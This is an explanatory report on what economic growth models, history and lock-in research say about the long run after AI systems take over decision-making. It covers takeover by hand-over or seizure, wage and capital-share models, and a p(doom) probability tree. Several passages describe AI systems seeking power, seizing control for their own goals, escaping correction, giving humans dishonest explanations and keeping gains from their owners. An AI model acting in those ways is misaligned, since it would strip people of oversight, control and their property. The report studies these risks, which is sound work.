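# After AI takes over decision-making: what economic models, history and research on lock-in say about the long run

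## What an AI takeover of decision-making means

An AI takeover of decision-making is the point after which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the most important decisions in a society and humans can no longer overrule them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, worries about losing control of machines go back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Economists came to the subject much later. Some now build models of economies in which machines do all the work and also decide what to make and how much to invest. Most writing on takeover concerns how likely it is. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that far less has been written about what AI systems with that much power would mean for people.

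Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the term in roughly this sense in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and stress that AI could take over without being conscious or hostile. A takeover does require that humans cannot take the decisions back. A bank that lets software trade on its behalf can switch the software off, so it has only delegated the decisions. If a small group of people seized a country with the help of AI, that would be a coup rather than an AI takeover, because they could still overrule their machines. "Loss of control", a phrase common in policy documents, overlaps with takeover but does not mean the same thing. A program that copied itself onto rented servers and evaded every attempt at removal would be out of control even if it decided nothing important. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can also lose control without any machine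 gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

Chin and colleagues also argue that control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone specific, at a specific level. A takeover may therefore have no specific date. Economic models usually need one, so they start at the moment AI takes control.

### Hand-over and seizure

In a hand-over, humans give up authority because machines make decisions at lower cost and rivals already let them. A manufacturer might let an AI system choose its suppliers because the system is faster and makes fewer mistakes than the purchasing department, which lowers costs. A competitor might go further and let its own system set prices and plan new plants. The first firm's owner may prefer to keep people in charge, but competition can force the owner to follow, as Growiec and Prettner argue, and the same pressure applies to whole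 economies and armies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that close supervision might not help, because AI labour would run too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Humans can lose control this way without anyone intending it, and they may still have the legal right to overrule the machines long after everyone able to use it has retired.

Competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI may not remove human managers entirely. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) observes that no corporation yet does without managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody can write into a rule beforehand. This is a good objection to machines that execute fixed rules, but a weaker one to a system that exercises judgement, especially if its judgement is better than the manager's. A law requiring human sign-off from every competitor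 would be a more serious obstacle, though it would have to bind rival countries too.

In a seizure, AI systems take authority to pursue their own goals. Bales reserves the word "takeover" for this case. The argument he sets out starts from the claim that some future systems will be goal-driven, meaning that they will choose actions because those actions promote some goal. Designers may want machines that they can direct at a target, or training may produce such machines by accident. Power, meaning anything that helps with a wide range of goals, such as money, computing or energy, would then be useful to almost any of them. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, goes further and concludes that AI with misaligned goals will try to disempower humanity, because doing so serves so many of those goals. Bales instead guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably,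 partly because people will act to reduce the risk. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, are also divided. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the threat seriously, while Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes much the same distinction between "passive" and "active" loss of control. In practice the two could overlap, since a seizure is easier once people have put AI in charge of military and economic systems. How AI takes over affects what happens afterward mainly through the position it leaves people in. After a slow handover, people may still legally own the assets and may have had years to choose the AI systems' goals, whereas after a seizure the systems' goals already conflict with theirs.

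### Work, decisions, ownership and goals

Discussions of AI and the economy often fail to distinguish who does the work, who makes the decisions, who owns the assets and who sets the goals. These roles are separate in a firm like Personless Corporation, which the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described in a 1986 story. As Reyes (2021) retells it, Rupert Personless and several partners set up the firm to manufacture small widgets, and it hires employees, comes to run a number of factories, goes public and gains more and more shareholders. Any one of the four roles could pass to machines while people kept the other three.

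Suppose robots and software take over only the work of making, packing and shipping a firm's widgets. Human managers still set the prices, human shareholders still collect the dividends, and the firm still exists to make them money.

If an AI system replaced a firm's managers but not its workers, it would choose suppliers, prices and sites for new plants, and people on the factory floor would take instructions from it. According to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025), Dan-Cohen held that replacing management with computers would barely affect a firm's operations or legal status, provided the automated decisions worked. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model of how firms might make this change. Several agents handle a decision in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce a new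 one. The best arrangement ranks agents by the ratio of their probability of correcting an error to their probability of introducing one, and the agent with the highest ratio goes last. Today that agent is likely to be a person. If machines overtake people on this ratio, the order reverses or people are no longer involved in the decision.

Ownership is also a separate matter, since an AI system could hold Personless shares and collect dividends while people ran and staffed the company. The law would have to allow this. Hadfield and Koh consider giving AI agents legal personhood, which would let them sue and be sued and would require them to have assets in their own name that a court could seize. Bayern and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, imagine a cloud-storage service, managed only by algorithms, that takes online payments and spends the money to keep itself running.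 The reverse is also possible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes AI-run corporations in which AI "employees" would do the work but have no legal identity for holding money.

People could also lose control of a firm's goals. Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. At Personless, the shareholders are the entity, and everything from the board to the stamping machines is the system. If a board asked an AI model every year what the company should aim for and always adopted its answer, people would still own the firm, run it and do its work, but they would no longer choose its direction. A firm's goals can also drift from what its shareholders want without anyone handing over the choice. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI system to writing a contract, because neither can cover every case in advance. Shareholders who want long-run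 profit may therefore end up with a machine that pursues something close to it but not the same.

A takeover, as defined above, concerns who makes the decisions. Humans could still own shares, the goals could still be ones that humans chose, and people could even keep their jobs. These arrangements might not last, and ownership looks the least secure. Shareholders depend on courts and ministries to enforce their claims, and after a takeover machines would be making decisions in those institutions too.

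### Terms from AI research and from growth economics

Transformative AI is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, so that all labour could be automated. An economy reaches full automation when it has used this technology to the point that no task needed for production or research requires a human any more. A country could have transformative AI and still keep human judges, by law or by preference.

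A bottleneck task limits total output because nothing else can substitute for it. Say that Personless has machines able to stamp 10,000 widgets an hour, but a human inspector must approve each batch of 100 and can manage only six batches an hour. Output is 600 widgets an hour, and more machines will not raise it. Growiec and Prettner apply this reasoning to managerial, political and military decisions. Production also depends on these, so if only humans may make them, human speed caps the growth of everything else. They conclude that full automation requires an AI takeover. The conclusion holds if people must approve each decision. It is less secure if people only keep a veto that they seldom use, since that takes little of their time, though a veto over decisions that nobody has time to examine may give them little control.

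In this report, AI systems are aligned when their goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humans. Growiec and Prettner give several reasons why this is hard to achieve. Intelligence can serve any goal, so making a machine more intelligent does not by itself make it kinder. People also cannot state exactly what they want, so they use proxies such as GDP per head, which tend to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes hard for them.

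Corrigibility has two meanings. In most AI safety writing, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. People can do neither after a takeover, so Growiec and Prettner require more of the system. It must correct its own goals when new facts show them to be wrong, and keep them sound as it improves itself or builds a successor. One of their examples is a pollutant whose dangers become apparent only with time, which a system that was aligned at the start but not corrigible would keep emitting.

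An economic growth model is a small set of equations that traces how an economy's output changes over time. It starts from a production function, which gives output $Y$ for any combination of inputs, in the simplest case capital $K$ (machines, buildings, computers) and labour $L$:

$$Y = F(K, L).$$

Then comes a saving decision. People can consume output or turn it into new capital, and a fraction $\delta$ of existing capital wears out each year, so capital changes by

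$$\dot{K} = Y - C - \delta K,$$

where $C$ is consumption. With capital of 300, output of 100 and 5% wear, 15 units go on replacement alone. If consumption is 80, capital grows to 305; if it is 90, capital shrinks to 295. The equation leaves open which it will be. In the plainest textbook version the economist fixes the saved share of output in advance. In most others a household or a benevolent planner chooses the whole path of consumption so as to maximise an objective function, typically

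$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, u(C(t))\, dt,$$

which adds up the satisfaction $u$ from consumption at every date and gives less weight to later dates, at the discount rate $\rho$.

A growth model needs a decision-maker, or a rule that stands in for one. The mathematics doesn't require the decision-maker to be human, or $C$ to be something that humans consume. An economist who hands the choice to a machine must specify what the machine maximises, and much of the result follows from that assumption. Economists can use such a model to work out where a given goal leads, but not to learn which goal real machines would have.

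### Four outcomes

The question, then, is conditional. Given that a takeover has happened, what happens over the following decades and centuries to

1. human survival,
2. human consumption,
3. human influence, and
4. the goals that steer the economy?

Researchers usually measure survival by the extinction hazard, the chance per unit of time that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far. Small hazards add up over long periods. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

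Most people today pay for what they consume by working. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the labour share, the fraction of total income paid for human work, has been around 60% in the United States for over a century. If it fell to zero, people would depend on what they owned or on transfers from others.

After a takeover, humans by definition can no longer overrule the machines. They may still have some influence through property, through bargaining, or because the machines take their wishes into account, but how much is an open question. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways of losing influence. In relative disempowerment, humans stay as rich as before or grow richer, while their share of resources and influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they also lose the means to meet their own needs. Because human consumption can rise while influence falls, a forecast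 that covers only one of them is incomplete.

It matters what the goals are and whether anything can still change them. Researchers use the term lock-in when a feature of the world, such as the values that guide decisions, is very likely to persist for a very long time.

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, and Growiec and Prettner find no historical precedent for one, or even a close analogy. All the evidence is therefore indirect. Growth models show what follows from stated assumptions about technology and goals, and models of competing machines do the same without a single planner. Historical cases show what happened to groups of people who lost power to other people. Research on lock-in examines whether a set of values could outlast every force that has changed values before. Tests of current AI systems measure how they behave while humans can still switch them off. Expert forecasts collect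 the judgement of people who have studied the question.

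## Growth models in which humans remain the owners

Economists usually treat AI as capital, and in most growth models they assume that human households own the capital. If machines take over all the work, the income they earn goes to these households, who decide how much to consume and how much to invest. In these models, people therefore keep control of the proceeds however far automation goes. Because economists build this ownership into the household's budget, the models are not evidence that people would keep control.

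*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) briefly surveys growth models of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do every task people can. The models differ in how easily machines replace workers, whether bottleneck tasks remain and how much machines speed up research. Depending on these assumptions, growth explodes or stays modest, and wages rise, stagnate or collapse. Some economists also account for the technology's possible harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, for example, show that a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. Their model assumes that society stays in control of the technology and can choose how fast to adopt it.

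### The hardware–software framework

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, start from physics. Making anything takes physical action and a set of instructions for that action. They call whatever performs the action hardware, $X$, and whatever supplies the instructions software, $S$:

$$\text{Output} = F(X, S).$$

At Personless, the widget firm described earlier, hardware would include the stamping machines, the packers' muscles and the computers. Software would include the engineers' know-how, the managers' plans and the computer programs. Machines can replace muscles and programs can replace brains, but hardware and software cannot replace each other because production needs both.

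Written out in full, the production function is

$$Y = F\big(\zeta N + K,\; A(hN + \psi\chi K)\big).$$

There are $N$ people, each with physical strength $\zeta$ and skill $h$. A fraction $\chi$ of the capital stock $K$ is compute, which here means computers, robots and other programmable machines. The programs have capability $\psi$, and $A$ is the stock of technological knowledge, which people and programs share. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so Growiec and colleagues assume that digital software can run on all available compute, and $\chi K$ therefore appears in both the software and hardware terms.

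If there is no compute and machines do all the physical work, the equation reduces to $Y = F(K, AhN)$, the standard model of an industrial economy. Human thinking is then the bottleneck. The result changes once compute can accumulate without limit. As capital per person rises, the two terms containing $N$ become negligible. If doubling both inputs doubles output, then

$$Y \approx F(K,\, A\psi\chi K) = K \cdot F(1,\, A\psi\chi).$$

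The number of people no longer appears in the equation. Better software still raises output, but by less and less, because hardware is now the scarce input. For one simple choice of $F$, a unit of hardware yields 1.8 units of output when $A\psi\chi$ is 9, 1.98 when it is 99, and never more than 2. Once the yield is close to that limit, output can grow only as fast as compute and robots do.

This is why the three economists expect growth to become about ten times faster. They estimate that processing power doubles every two to three years and world output every 20 to 30, so an economy tied to compute could grow far faster than today's. That growth would require enough energy and materials, which they assume never run short. Full automation is also an extrapolation from the data. In US data from 1968 to 2019, growing human skills contributed most to growth, and digital software came second.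 Automation was still partial in that period, so the economists had to treat people and programs as imperfect substitutes.

These models do give a good reason not to take comfort from the Industrial Revolution, when new jobs replaced old ones. Machines took over physical work then, and demand for thinking rose. When machines take over the thinking too, people have no third kind of work to move to.

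*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), a set of seminar slides, describes income as flowing to whichever input is scarce. That input was once physical labour, then machines, then skilled human work. Next comes digital software, and after full automation, compute and robots. The labour share falls towards zero, and people find work only where they cost less than machines.

The production function $F(X, S)$ relates inputs to output, but it doesn't specify who owns the inputs or how their earnings are spent. It counts every instruction as software, including a manager's decision about what to make. Under full automation, machines therefore supply the decisions as well as the labour, which is why Growiec and Prettner tie full automation to a takeover. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a post introducing the work, Growiec writes that future growth "will most likely no longer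 benefit humanity". He may be right, but he credits this view partly to his reading on AI risk, and $F(X, S)$ is equally compatible with growth that does benefit humanity.

### How fast the labour share can fall

The labour share depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change. The usual way to study it is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights on capital and labour, it is

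$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, as in a competitive market, then

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{1}{1 + (K/L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}}.$$

With an elasticity of 2, machines replace workers fairly easily and the exponent is one half. If there are 100 units of capital per worker, $(K/L)^{1/2}$ is 10, and labour gets one eleventh of income, or 9%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is minus one, and labour gets 99% of income with the same capital per worker.

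| Elasticity | Capital per worker | Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 30 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1% | 2,550 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 99% | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 99.99% | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows why the labour share is a poor guide to living standards. Workers in the fast-growing economy receive only 1% of total income, but each earns about twelve times as much as a worker in the economy that labour holds back, where workers receive nearly all of it. Almost all income in the fast-growing economy goes to owners of capital. If political influence follows income, its workers grow richer but lose influence, which is relative disempowerment.

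Wages need not rise, either. When machines become perfect substitutes for workers, adding machines does not raise the wage, because a fixed number of machines can do the work of one worker.

### Wages on the way to full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages on the way to that point. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the economy needs all of them, and workers benefit at first because only they can do the tasks that machines can't do yet.

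Suppose there are 10 units of capital for each unit of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of work on a task that both can do. When machines can do half the tasks, each automated task gets 20 units of capital and each remaining task gets 2 units of labour, so human work is scarce and pays well. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, both kinds of task get 11 units, and a unit of labour is worth the same as a unit of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate this case with tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of the tasks, then drop by about 85%. Rising wages during automation would therefore not be evidence that they will keep rising.

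Investment works in the other direction. More capital makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and the building of machines. Korinek and Suh run the race in four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and there is always something left for people. Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.
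- In the aggressive version full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In a "bout of automation", machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail resists them. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once enough new capital has made labour scarce again.

With the numbers that Korinek and Suh use, the wage falls by nearly two thirds under full automation, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, while the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. In the long run, the household in their model saves 56% of its income and consumes the other 44%, so its consumption also grows by 18% a year and hardly depends on its wage.

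That good outcome depends on a single representative household that owns all the labour and capital. A household with no capital would be left with the 0.5. Korinek and Suh use a single household to keep the mathematics manageable, and this works well for their question about wages. Even under full automation, a human in the model still chooses between consumption and investment, and nothing can overrule that choice.

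Two extensions change the outlook for wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even when some tasks always remain for people. But if machines automate research, technology improves fast enough to raise everyone's pay, including that of workers whom machines can fully replace. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely but do not combine them in one model.

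### Automation that pays for itself

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat workers and owners as separate sources of the savings that pay for new machines. Because part of those savings comes out of wages, a rapid wave of automation could undermine itself by shrinking wages before the machines earn enough to replace what workers used to save. Edhan and Hellman call the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings "automation breakaway".

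Their model adds a third input, artificial labour, to capital and human labour. It does the work of a person, but investors can buy it, own it and accumulate it. Write $Y_K$ and $Y_\Lambda$ for the incomes of capital and artificial labour, $s_K$ and $s_\Lambda$ for the shares of these incomes that their owners save, and $T$ for the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further. The surplus is

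$$B = s_K Y_K + s_\Lambda Y_\Lambda - T,$$

and breakaway requires that it not be negative.

In an economy with an income of 100, for example, 30 might go to capital, 20 to artificial labour and 50 to workers. Owners save 30% of their 50, or 15, and workers save 10% of theirs, or 5. If continued automation costs 18 a year, it needs some of the workers' savings. But if 15 units of income move from workers to artificial labour, owners save 19.5, which is enough to fund automation without the workers' savings, although total income has not grown. Edhan and Hellman show that this can happen even while further automation lowers output, so long as enough income moves to the owners.

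More artificial labour raises workers' total income in absolute terms if it is a weak enough substitute for them, and lowers it otherwise. If capital takes 30% of income, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of about 3.3 between the two kinds of labour.

In the final part of the model, an investor decides how long to keep using workers' savings. Using them carries an extra cost, such as paying intermediaries, and the investor can foresee that the savings will run out as wages shrink. The investor can do best by starting to use less of this money while it is still worth having. Workers would then still have their jobs when they lost whatever leverage they had as savers.

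Edhan and Hellman assume that artificial labour has owners and that the investor acts for itself, but their condition for breakaway would be the same whoever the owners were, even machines. Only what the owners save counts towards it, so with incomes and costs unchanged, an economy reaches breakaway sooner the less its owners consume, and soonest if they consume nothing.

### Work that might stay human

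Human work could keep its value if people insisted that humans do certain tasks. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If society reserved enough tasks for humans, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing, even if machines could do everything.

In Korinek and Suh's model, a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible gives up little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost all the output the economy could have had. People's preference for humans in certain jobs might also weaken. If AI judges turned out to be fairer and more consistent than human ones, defenders of human judges would have to justify the errors. A congregation might be unable to tell that its priest was a robot, because the robot was so good at the job or so skilful at seeming imperfect.

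In Edhan and Hellman's model, jobs could outlast most of their tasks. Suppose a job consists of ten core tasks and needs a person as long as at least one of them does. If machines can do 90% of all tasks, about 65% of such jobs still need a person. At 99%, about 10% do. Pay in the remaining jobs may keep rising, but total labour income can still fall to zero because the number of jobs can shrink faster than pay rises.

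The strongest argument that human work will stay well paid is the Baumol effect. If machines make most things cheap while some valued services still require people, consumers spend a growing part of their budgets on those services, and the labour share could even rise. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this depends on whether buyers see a machine-made alternative as reasonably close, not just on whether some jobs remain human. Some people would pay a great deal for a human violinist, but labour keeps a large share of income only if spending on human performers grows as fast as spending on everything machines make.

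Nostalgic jobs also depend on the people who want human priests and violinists having enough income to pay them, a condition none of these models examines. If most income went to owners who didn't care whether a person or a machine did the work, there would be little demand for these jobs.

### Capital in the 22nd century

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, extend the assumption of human ownership further into the future than most. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution, income inequality grows from generation to generation. In his account, the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their share keeps rising until a war occurs or an heir squanders the fortune. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once the economy is fully automated.

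Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands. When the rich accumulated capital, they lowered its return and raised wages, so inequality from this source corrected itself. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States (an elasticity below 1 in the table above). Once robots can use the hammers, this correction disappears, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital rises towards 100%.

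At that point the distribution of income matches the distribution of capital. In the United States the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Half the wealth of the poorer half is real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to making robots. Company shares matter more, and the richest 1% of households hold 54% of the listed shares Americans own. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

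It would not settle there if some people saved more than others. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends a quarter of the return, their fortunes grow by 20% and 15% a year. After a century, the first is 70 times as rich as the second and owns almost 99% of their combined wealth. Given enough time, any lasting difference in saving has this effect. Today, falling returns on capital or new entrepreneurs who started with nothing eventually limit the lead of a family that saves more. In the future Trammell and Patel describe, returns no longer fall as capital accumulates, and the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns.

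Attitudes to risk matter too. An investor who stakes everything on each promising venture will sooner or later lose it all, and one who takes no risks will fall behind. The Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake, balances these dangers by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, those who invest roughly in this way will, with near certainty, end up owning almost everything. Large investors also have access to better opportunities, since many of the fastest-growing firms are private. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. So Trammell and Patel expect the world to end up in the hands of people who

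1. start out richest,
2. save the most,
3. take the right amount of risk, and
4. can bind themselves and their heirs to go on doing so.

Poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones. They have grown quickly by giving better equipment to workers whose labor was poorly used, and that would no longer help.

Owning a small share of the wealth need not mean poverty. After a century, the impatient investor in the example has only 1% of the joint fortune but is more than a million times richer than at the start. Trammell and Patel also allow that wages could be very high in absolute terms. The risk of real poverty is greatest for people who start with no capital and whose labour is worth little, and for families that spend what they have, because they could never earn it back in an automated economy.

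The process also favours owners who spend little of their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that pass wealth on without letting heirs spend it quickly, and they note that an AI system may stick to a policy more easily than a person. In the extreme case, the most successful fortune would be managed by a machine, and no human would ever take more than a small amount from it. Humans would nominally own the fortune but have little control over it and get little use from it.

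### Taxing the owners

To prevent this, Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. It would slow growth more than such a tax does today, because growth in an automated economy depends on saving. They accept slower growth because they see essentially no other way to keep wealth from concentrating.

They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. People care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own consumption, so a tax on bequests should do less to discourage saving. Other ideas include helping small investors to pool their money and making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. Governments could also require the rich to spend a minimum amount each year, so that the wealth of the most frugal could not outgrow everyone else's. A tax on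 land and natural resources would not harm growth, but these account for only about 5% of world income.

The greatest obstacle is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor can put all new investment in the other country, without shipping any machines. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At 100%, it takes a year. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere, including in international waters and outer space. A small population limits the economy of a tax haven today, but an automated tax haven might outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish.

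All these proposals are remedies for inequality among humans, and they need a government that is accountable to people and can make the owners of capital pay. After a takeover, the AI systems would set any tax on capital.

### Whether people could keep what they own

In their introduction, Trammell and Patel say they are only working out what follows if one accepts Piketty's model and expects AI to make capital the driver of growth. Their prediction that wealth will end up with the patient rich therefore depends on ownership still being respected. Many readers will want to know whether it would be, but the essay covers this question less thoroughly than the economics.

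Trammell and Patel consider whether ordinary people would keep any political power. Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that democracy spread because industrial workers had economic power and could organise. If so, workers who lose that power may also lose the vote. Trammell and Patel reply that a group can also gain power from its ability to cause destruction, and that AI may spread this ability widely, for instance by making viruses easier to engineer. They think a society could, with some imagination, give people enough destructive power to demand a say but not enough to cause global collapse.

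A contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) objects, in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to control the human population or reduce it. Human control of the state depends on human officials, soldiers and police, the possibility of revolt, and elections. AI would weaken all of these at about the same time as it reduced the labour share. The objection is serious, because the power to destroy helps in bargaining only against someone with something to lose.

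The same reader expects AI systems rather than the heirs of today's rich to end up with the capital, and cites the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. When technology changes very fast, new kinds of capital keep appearing, and investors cannot buy a share of everything in advance. Whoever best understands what is about to become valuable gains at the expense of everyone else. The reader thinks this will be the AI systems, and that the human share of capital will therefore fall to roughly zero.

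Trammell and Patel also expect AI to be the better investor, but they assume that it invests on behalf of its clients. In their account, anyone can buy the best advice their budget allows, so AI's better judgement makes the owners richer. The objection works only if the systems keep the gains for themselves or for other machines, so the disagreement is more about alignment than economics. Human ownership could survive a very wide gap in ability if the advisers faithfully served their clients, much as a wealthy child can have a competent trustee. If the advisers had other goals, a gap that wide would leave the owners unable to notice what they were losing.

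Faithful advisers would not be enough to protect human owners after a takeover, because the machines running the courts would also have to honour human claims. Those machines might do so because people had built them to respect property, or because respecting it was useful in their dealings with one another, but they might also stop. The models in this section assume that nobody can refuse to pay an owner, so they cannot show whether the machines would keep honouring human claims.

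## A growth model that continues after the takeover

In most growth models, a human household decides how much to consume and how much to invest, so the models don't apply to an economy where humans make neither decision. Growiec and Prettner model such an economy, starting at the moment of the takeover, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they first circulated in March 2025 and revised in April 2026. P(doom) is the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity.

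Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth after a takeover, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk. They don't predict which outcome is likely. They model technology using the hardware–software framework, in which a fully automated economy grows about as fast as it can build computers and robots. In their central case, the economy grows 30% a year after a takeover, compared with 1.75% without one.

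### Whether explosive growth needs a takeover

Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth needs a takeover because high-level human decisions are bottleneck tasks.

But a human decision holds back growth only if people must make more such decisions as the economy grows. The inspector at Personless who approves every batch of widgets is a bottleneck, because twice as many widgets need twice as many approvals. The shareholders' choice of what the firm is for doesn't hold back growth, because they can vote on it once a year however many factories the firm has. Growiec stresses in his slides that technological knowledge is information, which any number of machines can use at once. A goal is also information, so any number of machines can follow the same one.

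The arithmetic of growth would allow humans to set the goals while machines made the decisions. To take an example that is not in the paper, suppose an economy growing at 30% a year stopped for one month each year so that people could review what the machines had done and change their instructions. Growth would fall to 27.5%, still more than 15 times the rate without a takeover.

However, a month might not be enough to understand what had happened. Output would double every 2.5 years while the reviewers had the same number of hours, so they would depend on AI to explain the economy to them. If the explanations were dishonest, a longer pause would not help much. Rivals are also a problem, because a competitor that never paused would be twice as large after 28 years and could win a war sooner than that. Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to hand over decisions is perhaps strongest in the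 military. The bottleneck argument is convincing there, since a delay of minutes can be fatal.

The paper also relies on the argument that AI systems will seek power. This argument does not involve bottlenecks, so if it is right, human goal-setting could end even if it had no economic cost.

In his slides, Growiec classifies the physicist Max Tegmark's "Enslaved God" scenario, in which people confine a superintelligent AI and use what it produces, as a case without a takeover. Yet in the paper, growth cannot explode without a takeover. Either the AI's keepers would slow it down a great deal or, as seems more likely, the paper's list of scenarios omits one in which people keep control and growth still explodes. Growiec and Prettner also cite a result that explosive growth requires full automation of either production or research, but not both, so people could stay in charge of the other.

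Bottlenecks explain why people could not keep making most decisions in such an economy, but not why they would lose final control over its goals. That conclusion requires assuming either that the machines are unaligned or that rivals would exploit any delay.

### Four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner arrange the possible futures as a tree with four junctions. Transformative AI arrives with probability $p_1$. If it arrives, it takes over with probability $p_2$. If it takes over, its goals are misaligned with probability $p_3$. If they are aligned, the AI is still non-corrigible with probability $p_4$. Doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, follows from misalignment or from non-corrigibility:

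$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[\, p_3 + (1-p_3)\, p_4 \right].$$

If all four probabilities are 0.5, misalignment contributes 12.5% and non-corrigibility 6.25%, so p(doom) is about 19%. There is a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives, a 25% chance that it arrives without taking over, and a 6% chance of a takeover that goes well.

The 19% includes futures without a takeover, so it is the wrong figure for what happens after one. Given a takeover, the probability of doom is $p_3 + (1-p_3)p_4$, which in this case is 75%. The table applies the same calculation to two other sets of values from the paper.

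| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | p(doom) | Doom, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 19% |

People who agree on p(doom) can therefore disagree completely about what life under AI rule would be like. All these values are illustrative, and as far as Growiec and Prettner know, nobody has yet asked experts to estimate the four probabilities separately.

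The tree's endings are also assumptions. Every takeover by a misaligned AI leads to doom, and so does every takeover by an aligned AI that is not corrigible. The tree has no branch where an AI with other goals leaves people a modest living, or where an AI that cannot correct itself never needs correcting. It also treats disempowerment inconsistently. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, so people permanently lose control even in the good outcome. They count this loss as doom only when the machines fail to provide for people, so the tree sorts futures by human welfare and gives little information about human influence.

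### The good outcome

In the good outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", the AI maximises exactly what a benevolent human planner would. The extinction hazard from AI is zero, and people consume what a fully automated economy can supply.

Even this AI would need a rule for adding up the welfare of different people, and Growiec and Prettner show that the usual rules lead to very different societies. An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's satisfaction might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised the average would prefer a small population, and might get it by anything from birth control to killing. One that considered only the worst-off person would redistribute until everybody consumed the same amount. No government has been able to carry any of these rules to its limit, but an AI powerful enough to control population and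 incomes could. Many people could therefore fare badly under an AI that most philosophers would call aligned.

### Five failures

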